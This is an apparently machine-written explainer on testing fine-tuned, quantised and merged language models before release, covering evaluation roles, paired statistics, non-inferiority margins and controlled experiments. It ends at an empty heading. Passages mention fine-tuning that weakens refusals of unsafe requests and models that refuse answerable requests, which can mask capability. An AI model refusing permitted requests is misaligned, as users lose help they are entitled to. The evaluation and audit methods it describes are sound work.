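# Testing modified AI models before release: internal evaluation and independent audit

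## Modified models and the tests they face before release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what it writes in reply to a prompt. A developer sets the weights by training the model on text. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many organisations change an existing one instead. The result is called a modified model, and testers compare it with the unmodified version, called the reference model. The organisation making the change may be the original developer preparing an update, or a company, hospital or university group that has downloaded someone else's weights.

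A company might modify a general-purpose model to give more cautious medical advice. If a user asks about a tight chest after exercise, the unmodified reference model might list muscle strain first, while the company wants the modified model to urge prompt medical attention. This example is invented, but similar work is common. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven existing models on legal and on medical material. They used one set of 60,000 worked examples for each field, about half of them from the field itself.

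### Ways of changing a model

The company would probably begin with instruction fine-tuning, which trains the model further on prompts paired with desired answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring program (often a second model trained on human ratings) gives each a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more frequent.

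Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to do any of these kinds of training while learning and storing far fewer numbers. The trainer leaves an original block of weights W unchanged and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction needs only 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Using fewer numbers does not similarly limit the correction's effect, because the product BA can change every entry of W.

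Knowledge editing has a narrower aim, which is to change one fact by finding weights that affect it and changing them directly, for instance so that the model gives a drug's revised maximum dose. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, such as instructions for making a toxin, typically by training the model away from correct answers on that material while also training it on other material it should retain. Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, often by simple averaging, without further training.

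Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, say four instead of sixteen, which cuts the memory needed to roughly a quarter but introduces rounding errors. A quantised model is therefore a modified model, which is easy to forget, perhaps because quantisation isn't intended to change a model's answers, such as its medical advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments and government bodies, lists quantisation choices among the things that can leave a model running in a degraded state that average scores may not reveal.

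The company can also combine these methods. It might fine-tune with LoRA, apply preference optimisation, merge the result with an earlier version and then quantise the merged model. Each step produces a model that differs from the one the company tested at the step before.

### Three questions about the medical model

Tests of a modified model before release check whether the intended behaviour changed, whether other capabilities survived, and whether new hazards appeared. A test that covers one of these may not cover the other two.

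To find out whether the behaviour changed, testers ask both models the same patients' questions and count how often each recommends seeing a doctor. The International Network would call this a propensity evaluation, which measures how likely a model is to respond in a certain way, rather than a capability evaluation, which measures how well it performs a task. The Network's guidance for new outside testers excludes propensity evaluations, so it would help them run a medical exam but teach them little about measuring caution.

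Capability preservation is how well the modified model keeps what the reference model could do outside the target of the change. For the medical model, that includes arithmetic, programming, translation and, less obviously, medicine itself. Thede and colleagues sort the abilities worth checking into what a model can do when prompted ideally, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions, such as keeping to an output format or calling a software tool. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter model in their study scored about the same as before on standard tests of general knowledge (up 0.4 percent) and instruction following (up 0.7 percent), but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4 percent. A company that ran only the two familiar tests would have missed this loss. Before they see results, testers need to set a statistical threshold for how large a loss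 still counts as "preserved".

A capability confound is a change in a behavioural score that comes from lost or gained ability. Suppose the modified model recommends a doctor twice as often as the reference model did. The training may have shifted its tendency, as intended, or it may have damaged its ability to tell angina from a pulled muscle, so that it now recommends a doctor for everything. The behavioural score rises either way, so someone has to test the model's medical ability too. Testers can also mistake a change in behaviour for a change in ability. A model that declines to answer exam questions will look as if it has lost medical knowledge, which is one reason the International Network advises testers to read transcripts, where subtle refusals show up, as well as totals.

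*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows safety engineering in defining a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, meaning a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. Excess caution could itself be a hazard. If a bystander asks how to perform chest compressions, a model that only advises consulting a professional withholds steps the bystander needs. Other hazards might have nothing to do with medicine. For example, the fine-tuning could weaken the model's refusals of dangerous chemistry requests, and neither the patients' questions nor the arithmetic test would include such a request. Testers can write down in advance which behaviour should change and which capabilities should stay, but they can't list every hazard. They have to search for hazards, so a clean result depends heavily on how thoroughly they looked.

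### From training run to release decision

The International Network asks evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run any tests. It treats preregistration (writing down and approving the planned experiments before work on the model begins) as best practice. For the medical model, this means that before training, the company scores the reference model, then decides what will count as more cautious and how much decline in other areas it will accept. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, considers outside reviews of test methods most valuable early on, while the developer can still change the design.

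The training run then produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of the weights, and the company's staff test several and choose one. If they choose the checkpoint with the best caution score, that score slightly overstates how cautious the model is, because some of its lead over the others will be luck. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a new set of patients' questions gives a fairer estimate.

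The chosen candidate goes through the fuller round of internal testing, which is done by the organisation that made or modified the model. The Frontier Model Forum says this typically has two stages at the largest developers. Capability assessments determine whether a model crosses a threshold linked to severe harm, such as being able to give substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. If it does, mitigation assessments determine whether the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum's account does not cover general performance testing, so a developer could complete both stages carefully and still not know whether its cautious medical model can do basic arithmetic.

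External evaluation usually takes place at this stage. People outside the organisation test the model with whatever access they are given, and the Forum distinguishes three uses for their work. They can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or by checking its methods and reasoning. In this case, they would ask the model the company's own patients' questions again and score the answers in the same way. They can also test the same claims with their own methods, as when emergency physicians write new cases and try to talk the model out of its caution. Finally, they can provide skills or staff that the developer lacks, such as a toxicologist who builds a test on poisonings. This third use improves the testing but does little to check the company. Rerunning the tests is a real check, although the Forum concedes that it may require a near-identical version of the model and complete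 records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get.

Before release, someone also has to quantise the model, write its standing instructions and install it on servers. To catch damage at this stage, the International Network recommends comparing results with scores published by the developer or others and investigating any large gap. A newly modified model usually has no published scores, but its reference model probably does, so a tester can first run the reference model on the same equipment and check that its results match them.

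An independent audit can run alongside the company's internal evaluation or follow it. Auditors examine evidence that tests of the finished model can't provide, such as training records, the checkpoints the company rejected and its reasons for releasing the one it kept. The depth of these audits varies enormously. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that tensions over publishing the findings soon followed. They add that outside evaluators can check not only the model before release but also a product built on it, its deployment in a particular setting, and the system once people are using it.

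The release decision itself normally stays with the developer, subject to whatever legal duties apply.

### Who does the testing

Longpre and colleagues describe a spectrum of independence that runs from in-house (first-party) to contracted (second-party) to independent (third-party) evaluation. Other sources define "second party" differently. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, use it only for a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency buying a system, or for someone that counterparty hires. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines second parties as those with a "user interest" in the thing being tested, including purchasers, consumer groups and some regulators.

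The differences matter once a company pays for an evaluation. Suppose the company pays a firm of clinicians to test its medical model and directs their work. Longpre and colleagues would call this second-party evaluation. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary it is still a first-party activity, because the clinicians act on the provider's behalf and under its control. Raji and colleagues observe that some people would call it a third-party audit, but add that the payment may disqualify it as external oversight. The three-step scheme of Longpre and colleagues seems the most useful for AI. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluators typically get access because a developer invites or pays them, and the ISO/IEC scheme could classify many of the paid engagements as first-party, obscuring the outside involvement. Still, a reader who sees "third-party tested" in a company's announcement would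 do well to check who paid, who chose the tests and who could publish the results.

Evaluation, verification and audit are different kinds of work, whoever does them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation operating it. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the organisation meets a standard or that its information is accurate.

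In the medical example, evaluation means putting 500 patients' questions to the model and counting the referrals. If the company has announced that its model recommends urgent care in 95 percent of emergencies, verification means checking that figure against the logs or by rerunning the test. An auditor would also check whether the company finalised its questions before training, whether it left out unfavourable runs and whether its release process followed its own policy. The auditor needs criteria to judge against, and ISO/IEC requires that they exist before the audit starts.

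Both definitions of an audit allow a company to audit itself, and companies often do. In an independent audit, the auditors come from outside the company, see non-public information and reach conclusions the developer does not control. Brundage and colleagues want such audits because developers have a limited ability to foresee the risks of what they build, and because they are judging whether a product is safe enough while also trying to ship it.

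### Recommending a model someone else made

Decisions to recommend a model, like decisions to release it, depend on these tests. A medical association might advise its members to use the cautious model, or a hospital group might put it on an approved list. The association didn't train the model and probably ran few of the tests, yet its members will rely on its advice. It can question the model like anyone else, but it can't easily see the rejected checkpoints or the training data. Kalkar and colleagues find that organisations adopting AI rarely have the developer information they need to evaluate a tool in their own setting.

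That leaves the association relying on other people's reports. Brundage and colleagues say the choice is usually between company statements, which draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, and outside assessments, which may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack access. They propose a credible audit that many adopters can share, so that each one doesn't have to repeat the investigation.

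Brundage and colleagues limit their audit proposal to companies that train the most capable models or significantly extend those models' capabilities, and they focus on models whose weights are not public. A small firm that makes an existing model more careful about chest pain would probably not be covered. The association could then end up recommending an unaudited modification of an audited model. The reference model's audit is still useful, and an audit of a company building on that model would not be fully credible without it. But the reference model's audit does not carry over to the modified model. Kalkar and colleagues hold that a finding covers the version that the evaluators examined and the uses they specified, and that derivative changes call for a new review.

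Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's own testing of a modified model is sometimes enough. They would decide based on how the model is used. The same model might draft emails or screen job applicants, and only the screening may warrant independent verification. Giving patients medical advice seems much closer to screening applicants than to drafting emails, but a developer may not know at release that anyone will recommend its model for medical advice.

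## Measuring whether capabilities survived

The company with the cautious medical model can't recheck everything the reference model could do, so it starts by choosing the capabilities its users rely on and finding a benchmark for each. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts, checked for forgetting with five benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), MATH-500 (mathematics), BBH (reasoning) and HumanEval+ (programming). These are sensible choices, but they probably would not have revealed the multilingual loss that Thede and colleagues found after legal training.

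### The paired comparison

The tester runs the reference model and the modified model on the same items, with the same prompts, sampling settings, numerical precision and scoring code. Published results don't always meet this standard. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected public item-by-item results for compressed models and their originals. In some leaderboard pairs, the two models had answered different sets of items, which readers could not have known from the total scores alone.

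A model's answers can vary between runs even under identical conditions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an unmodified Llama-3.1 8B model twice with the same command on about 25,000 items, and 1.3 percent of the scores changed. Switching the hardware or the serving software changed 2.4 to 2.8 percent. Computers round numbers differently depending on the order of the arithmetic, and a tiny difference can change which word the model produces. Comparing the reference model with itself first, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does, therefore helps show how much change occurs without any modification.

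Suppose the company uses 1,000 reasoning items. Both models are right on 700 and both are wrong on 200. Only the reference model is right on 55, and only the modified model is right on 45. Accuracy fell from 75.5 to 74.5 percent, so the net change d is -1 percentage point. The share q of items on which exactly one model is right is 10 percent.

The standard error describes how far the measured change would typically fall from the change on an unlimited supply of similar items. For n shared items it is

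SE = √((q − d²) / n)

The formula follows from scoring each item as -1 (lost), 0 (no change) or +1 (gained). The average of these scores is d and the average of their squares is q, so their variance is q − d². In the example, the standard error is √((0.10 − 0.0001)/1,000), or 1.0 point, which gives an approximate 95 percent interval of -3 to +1 points for the change.

If the company had only the two totals, it would have to treat the runs as unpaired, as though each model had answered its own random set of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for that case, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies:

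SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

This comes to 1.9 points for the same data. Matching the answers item by item roughly halves the error. Achieving the same reduction without matching would take almost four times as many items.

Both formulas assume the items are independent. If the 1,000 items were 200 patients' cases, each worded five ways, they would contain less information than 1,000 separate cases. Miller shows how to correct for this by treating each group of related items as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error for one model's score was three times the uncorrected one.

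### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The interval from -3 to +1 includes zero, so the company could truthfully report no statistically significant loss. But the data are also compatible with a loss of 3 points, so the company could not claim that reasoning was preserved. Using fewer items would make a result of "no significant difference" more likely, and with 50 items even a badly damaged model might pass.

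The trouble is that an ordinary significance test starts by assuming no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the modified model is worse by at least some margin, and the tester has to produce evidence that it isn't. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, fixed before anyone sees the data. For a margin m and a one-sided 5 percent test, the modified model passes if

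d − 1.645 × SE > −m

With a 2-point margin, the company's model fails, because the lower confidence bound is −1 − 1.645, or about −2.6, which is below −2. The company has shown neither that reasoning declined nor that it survived, so it needs more test items.

With very many items the opposite can happen, and a test of "no effect" can flag effects far too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had enough paired trials for this, more than 11,000. If the company used 20,000 items and measured a loss of half a point, with q still at 10 percent, the loss would be statistically significant, but the model would comfortably pass a 2-point margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares puzzles in English and Korean, found this pattern in four models. Their gaps between the languages were significant but at most 4.8 points, and the margin was 10. A 10-point margin may suit puzzles, but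 on a test of drug doses it would let a company call a capability "preserved" after a serious decline.

Statistics can't determine the right margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 points for accuracy and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a human review. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) prefers margins based on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, to round numbers. Noise between training runs is one possible guide. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) also set a 2-point margin, and found afterwards that this was close to the average gap between the best and worst of three training runs of the same model. The medical company might reasonably set a margin of 1 point for drug doses and 3 points for writing poetry.

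A company that chose its margin after seeing the results could pick one that its model already met. The ordinary equivalence test doesn't protect against this, but *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods for margins that depend on the data. A tester who has no margin can report the smallest one that the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does, and let readers decide whether it is small enough.

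Published claims of equivalence seldom meet the basic requirement of a numerical margin set in advance. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none that met it. Six included a number, but in each case it was the measured result.

### How many items it takes

Before testing, the company can work out how many items it needs. If the modification truly changes nothing, the number that gives it an 80 percent chance of passing (80 percent power) is

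n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × q / m²

With q at 10 percent and a 2-point margin, the formula gives 1,546 items. A 1-point margin requires four times as many. So does a 2-point margin if the modification actually lowers the score by 1 point, because only 1 point of room remains. Singh presents the formula as the requirement for showing equivalence in both directions, which also means ruling out a gain larger than the margin. For that purpose, 1,546 items would give only about 60 percent power, and reaching 80 percent would take about 2,140. Only losses matter when testing whether capabilities survived, so 1,546 is the right number here.

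The tester doesn't know q in advance. Singh estimated q from 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The table shows the median q for four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items on which exactly one model is right | Items needed for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 |
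| MMLU (exam questions) | 14.0% | 2,164 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items, because compression changes fewer of its scores. These figures may not apply to fine-tuning, which could change more answers or fewer. It is safest to measure q on a few hundred items with the two models being compared, and then calculate n.

Some benchmarks are too small to test a tight margin. The original HumanEval programming test has 164 problems. At a q of 10 percent, the tightest margin it can test with 80 percent power is about 6 points. Asking each question several times helps somewhat. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The extra answers average out randomness in the replies, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only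 198 questions.

Adding test items also can't remove the chance variation between training or compression runs. Singh compressed four models with two methods, five times each, changing only the sample of text used to tune the compression. Each model was tested on two benchmarks, and in five of the eight comparisons, which method did better depended on the sample. A company releasing one checkpoint can ignore this variation and test that checkpoint, but if it repeats the training, it needs to test the new model.

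### Equal scores, changed answers

In the company's example, the model lost 55 correct answers and gained 45, a net drop of 1 point. If it had lost 50 and gained 50, the two accuracies would have been the same. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the net change as 100(G − L)/N, where G is the number of answers gained, L the number lost and N the number of items. The accuracies before and after are not enough to calculate L.

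Such cancellation is common. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, Singh found identical accuracy for the compressed model and the original, but in 128 of these the two models answered different questions correctly. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others.

Researchers disagree about how much the share of changed scores matters. Kübler and colleagues consider it a poor sign of damage. One 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B changed 8.7 percent of scores with no loss of accuracy. Another version, which stored only the model's working memory in 8 bits, changed 9.0 percent and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, a statistically clear decline. Kübler and colleagues instead check whether more than half of the changes are losses, since only then has accuracy fallen. Singh wants developers to report the changed share beside the net change.

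Kübler and colleagues seem right on the question of whether average ability survived. But a clinic that had checked the old model's answers to its 50 most common questions would care about each answer that changed, even if the average stayed the same, and especially if one of those answers gave a drug dose. A tester who already has the paired results can report Singh's extra number without more testing, and the clinic would then know to check the answers again.

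A model can also get a question wrong after modification without having lost the knowledge. Models sometimes guess, so *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) subtracts the losses that guessing alone would produce. For two models that each score 70 percent on four-option questions, the correction is 3 percent of the questions. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that models answered between 6.4 and 56.1 percent of questions correctly at some checkpoint during training but incorrectly at the last one. Many answers switched between right and wrong several times. The clinic should therefore ask for a drug dose several times before concluding that the model has forgotten it.

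### A worked example: FORM-8B

FORM is a programming language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic calculations. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 4,633 examples of FORM programs and related questions. The resulting model, FORM-8B, gave the exact expected output on 97.7 percent of 664 programming tasks, compared with none for the reference model.

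Chargeishvili then checked three general benchmarks and reported "minimal degradation". The preservation table gives accuracies and item counts but no item-by-item results, so the intervals below treat the runs as unpaired. These intervals are this reference work's own calculation, using Miller's formula.

| Benchmark | Items | Qwen3-8B | FORM-8B | Change (points) | Approximate 95% interval (points) |
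|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9,183 | 76.5% | 73.9% | -2.6 | -3.8 to -1.4 |
| GSM8K | 200 | 92.0% | 90.5% | -1.5 | -7.0 to +4.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 63.4% | 62.8% | -0.6 | -11.0 to +9.8 |

The MMLU result shows a small loss that is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The other two measured changes are smaller, but the evidence for them is much weaker, and neither result rules out a large loss. HumanEval has the smallest measured decline, but its result is compatible with a fall of 11 points.

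Pairing would narrow the intervals, but not enough to support the claim. If exactly one of the two models was right on 10 percent of items, the interval would run from about -5.9 to +2.9 points for GSM8K and from -5.4 to +4.2 for HumanEval. With a 2-point margin, none of the three benchmarks would pass. Without pairing, the smallest margins the one-sided test would support are about 3.6 points for MMLU, 6.1 for GSM8K and 9.4 for HumanEval.

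In the paper's abstract, Chargeishvili describes general reasoning and coding as preserved within 2.6 percentage points. That figure is the largest decline measured, so it can't also be the standard the model had to meet. Chargeishvili was more careful with the FORM tasks, reporting intervals and using McNemar's test, which counts only the items on which two models disagree, and warning that benchmarks of 41 and 22 gradable tasks are too small to separate the leading models. The results on 200 mathematics problems and 164 programming problems would have benefited from the same caution.

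FORM-8B may still be an excellent tool. A physicist who needs FORM code would probably accept a 2.6-point loss on general exam questions, and might accept a larger one. But someone who also plans to use the model for ordinary programming has little evidence that this ability survived.

### What the benchmarks can get wrong

A benchmark can still mislead a tester who does all of this correctly. One problem is saturation, where a model already answers nearly every item correctly. If the items are easy, the modified model may keep getting them right while losing harder skills that the benchmark doesn't cover. GSM8K is nearly saturated for Qwen3-8B, which scores 92 percent.

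Questions that are far too hard are no more useful than ones that are far too easy. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its answers. The model got 5,604 of them right every time or wrong every time. They suggest dropping such questions, which nearly halves the length of the test and keeps most of the questions whose scores change. The tester would then need to adjust the margin, because a 2-point loss on the full set would be nearly 4 points on the shorter one.

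Contamination occurs when a model has seen benchmark questions during training. If the reference model memorised some answers, a modification that disturbs those memories will look like a loss of skill. If the fine-tuning data contains the questions, it can inflate the modified model's score and hide a real loss. Comparing the two models doesn't cancel contamination unless it affects both equally. Chargeishvili checked that no FORM test instruction appeared word for word in the training data, but this check can't catch rewordings or anything the reference model learned earlier. New, unpublished questions are a better safeguard. Rephrased versions of old questions, which Thede and colleagues include, help to show whether a score depends on familiar wording.

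The scoring program can also mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's GSM8K replies, and measured accuracy on the same replies rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. Kübler and colleagues discarded a mathematics benchmark for Llama-3.3 70B because a mismatch in how answers were extracted left even the unmodified model scoring near zero. They also saw a 4-bit version of that model fall by 39 points, which suggested a bug in the serving software, because the drop was much smaller in other software. Fine-tuning often changes how a model formats its answers, so extraction errors can easily affect only one of the two models being compared. Testers should separately count the answers the program can't read, and read a sample of them.

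Prompts can also affect scores. Singh varied the evaluation settings for one small unmodified model and compared the effect with compressing the model. Depending on the setting, the share of scores that changed was 0.84 to 1.59 times the share that changed under compression. The study was exploratory and used 600 items, but it suggests that one prompt is a weak basis for a claim about ability. The company could use several wordings for each item and treat them as a cluster.

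An average across benchmarks can hide a loss in one skill. If four benchmarks each rise by 1 point and the fifth falls by 8, the average change is only -0.8. *InstructReplay* reports both the mean decline, counting gains as zero, and the largest single decline, which here would be 1.6 and 8 points. Kübler and colleagues similarly distinguish pooling all the items, which best detects a small loss spread across many skills, from testing the largest drop, which works better when only one skill has suffered. A tester who checks many benchmarks will find some drops by chance, and software such as *evalci* (2026) can correct for the number of comparisons.

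A developer who claims that five capabilities survived should show that each one passes a test against its own margin. If each test has an 80 percent chance of passing when nothing has changed, and the tests are independent, all five will pass only about a third of the time. Raising the overall chance to 80 percent would take about 2,800 items per benchmark instead of 1,550, again with a q of 10 percent and a 2-point margin.

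## Controlled experiments: what a modification changes besides its target

Controlled experiments help testers choose which capabilities to check after a model is modified. Researchers change a known model in a known way, keep other conditions as fixed as they can, and measure abilities that nobody meant to change. They have found losses in abilities that a developer might not think to check. They have also found that lost ability can distort safety tests, sometimes making a model look more dangerous than it is and sometimes less.

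### Losses after legal and medical training

Thede and colleagues built the CapTrack suite from 28 existing benchmarks and cut them to about 19,300 samples to keep testing practical. One part tests what a model can do, including its knowledge, reasoning, and robustness to rewording and to other languages. Another tests what it does by default, which covers whether it answers or refuses, how much relevant information it gives, and how long its replies are. Another tests how it carries out instructions and also covers long documents, citations, and consistency over several turns of a conversation.

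This division helps trace faults. Suppose the cautious medical model stops giving the maximum dose of a drug. The model may have lost the figure, may now refuse to state it, or may write it in a format that the hospital's software can't read. Each fault needs a different repair, and a single accuracy score would not show which one occurred.

The seven models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had between 4 and 80 billion weights. Thede and colleagues trained them with instruction fine-tuning, preference optimisation, or one followed by the other, with a single pass through the training data each time. They ran the suite three times on each resulting model and averaged the scores. Averaging evens out randomness in the answers, but not differences between training runs.

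They report each result as a relative change:

change = 100 × (modified score − reference score) / reference score

A fall from 80 to 76 percent and a fall from 40 to 36 percent are both 4 points, but the relative changes are -5 percent and -10 percent. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that reporting relative changes makes models with high starting scores look more stable. Readers also can't compare these relative changes directly with a non-inferiority margin set in percentage points.

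The table gives the average changes in each family after instruction fine-tuning on the legal data.

| What changed | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | -2.1% | -13.5% | -2.9% |
| Covering the relevant information | -0.9% | -14.1% | -18.5% |
| Length of replies | -3.4% | -35.8% | -39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | -6.9% | -41.3% | -46.5% |

Qwen looks like the best choice except on the multilingual tests, where Gemma was largely unaffected. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model lost multilingual robustness even though it kept its familiar benchmark scores, and the Llama family lost as much as 29.4 percent on the multilingual tests. A company with patients who write in several languages might therefore prefer Gemma, despite its larger losses elsewhere. Larger models did not consistently keep more of their abilities than smaller ones, except in citing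 sources.

Some of the losses would be easy to miss in a quick check. Models still formatted citations correctly but more often cited the wrong source. They handled single tool calls about as well as before but did worse on tasks that needed several. When a request left out necessary information, Gemma models complied 54.9 percent less often, usually refusing instead. Patients often leave out necessary information, so the medical company would want to know this.

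Not every change in the table is damage. A hospital might want shorter replies without emojis, and Thede and colleagues leave it to the model's users to judge which changes are harmful. They also found that many models whose default behaviour had changed a lot still performed well when prompted appropriately. The company may be able to repair the behaviour of those models with better standing instructions, but it can't restore lost knowledge that way.

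Fourteen of the suite's 52 measures use another language model as a judge. When Thede and colleagues rescored replies with different judges, the measured changes typically varied by about 1.1 percentage points. Judge error therefore can't explain a 39 percent fall in length, but it could account for much of a 2 percent fall in another measure.

### Why preference optimisation loses less

Averaged over the suite, instruction fine-tuning caused much larger losses than preference optimisation. But in the main runs, preference optimisation used different data and one-fifth the learning rate. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, so this difference alone might have explained the result. Thede and colleagues therefore matched the two methods on number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. Preference optimisation caused a loss of 2.71 percent, compared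 with 12.66 percent for instruction fine-tuning. Its loss in the main runs had been only slightly smaller, at 2.43 percent.

The two training objectives suggest a reason. Instruction fine-tuning minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the next piece of the desired answer, and p is the probability that the model gives it. The pressure to change fades only as the model comes close to reproducing the training answer word for word. Any style in those answers comes along with the content, including their length.

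The version of preference optimisation in this experiment minimises

−log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))])

Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one, p₀ is the probability under the reference model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The bracket measures how much more the modified model favours the better answer than the reference model did. The pressure on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(β × bracket), which starts at 0.5 because the bracket starts at zero. With β at 0.1, as in these experiments, the pressure falls to a fifth of its starting value when the bracket reaches 22. The model only has to favour the better answer by enough more than it did at the start, and doesn't have to imitate either answer.

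Thede and colleagues think this tie to the reference model is the likely cause, but their comparison does not isolate it. Model answers and ranked pairs contain different text even when the two datasets match in size and subjects, and the researchers concede they can't fully separate the method's effect from that of its data.

The small losses from preference optimisation do not seem to mean that it taught the models little about law. On LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, the seven models gained 4.3 percent on average from preference optimisation in the main runs and 2.3 percent from instruction fine-tuning. The medical results were less clear. Instruction fine-tuning improved all seven models more than preference optimisation did on a test of distinguishing causes from correlations in research passages. But when a judge model compared replies to patients' questions with the source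 of each reply hidden, the instruction-tuned models won 8.9 to 42.2 percent of the comparisons with their own originals. The preference-optimised models won 68.8 to 88.5 percent, helped by training data that directly encoded what counts as good medical advice.

A company that used only the research-passage test would have concluded that its instruction fine-tuning had worked. Its patients might have found that it hadn't, which would be a problem with the target of the change rather than a side effect.

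Preference optimisation lowered multilingual robustness by around 9 percent in the worst-affected families and made Llama models refuse unsafe requests 7.1 percent less often. In a smaller experiment with reinforcement learning on three models, average losses were about 4 percent, but the Llama model became noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to a format.

Running preference optimisation after instruction fine-tuning reversed some of the losses. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 percent, and its coverage of relevant information went from 14.1 percent below the reference model to 4.8 percent above it. Thede and colleagues warn that such a recovery may be superficial, since a model can raise its coverage by padding its answers. Checking for this would require reading the replies.

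### The price of preserving more

A developer that finds a loss may try to keep the modified model closer to the original. Merging is one way to do so. In its simplest form, every weight becomes

merged weight = (1 − a) × reference weight + a × modified weight

and the developer chooses a between 0 and 1. Thede and colleagues used a more elaborate method that keeps only the largest tenth of the changes before combining the models, and they tried five other variants on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each case, a higher a improved legal performance and increased the losses elsewhere. No variant avoided the trade.

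The same happened with LoRA. With a higher-rank correction, meaning larger matrices B and A, the model learned more law and forgot more of everything else. Raising the learning rate had the same effect at ranks 8, 16 and 32. Lowering the rank or learning rate to reduce forgetting therefore also reduces how much law the model learns.

Changing the training data did not solve the problem either. Thede and colleagues replaced the legal text with the same amount of general-purpose training material, since the narrowness of legal text could explain the losses. Some capabilities did better and others, including refusal of unsafe requests, did worse. Removing the general material from the legal mixture also had mixed effects. This suggests that even a company adding only broad, ordinary instructions to its training data should test for losses.

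The most promising method was to merge the instruction-tuned model with the original and then apply preference optimisation. This recovered some of the legal gains and kept some of the benefit of merging, but the trade-off remained. Thede and colleagues tested the method on one model in one field.

The gains from a modification also need checking, because they may not extend far beyond the training data. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen models on 10.7 million human choices from 160 psychology experiments to predict what a participant would choose next. LoRA rank strongly affected how well the models did this. A model with 0.6 billion weights and a rank of 64 predicted choices slightly better than one with 14 billion weights and a rank of 4.

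All fourteen modified models beat the best unmodified model, which had 14 billion weights, when tested on new participants in familiar kinds of experiment. Only three beat it on eighteen experiments outside the training set. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models' predictions are trustworthy for the kinds of experiment in the training data but unvalidated beyond them. A developer could easily overvalue a modification's gains if its test cases resemble its training cases too closely. The medical company should include complaints in its tests that its training examples never mention.

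### One-letter answers to dangerous questions

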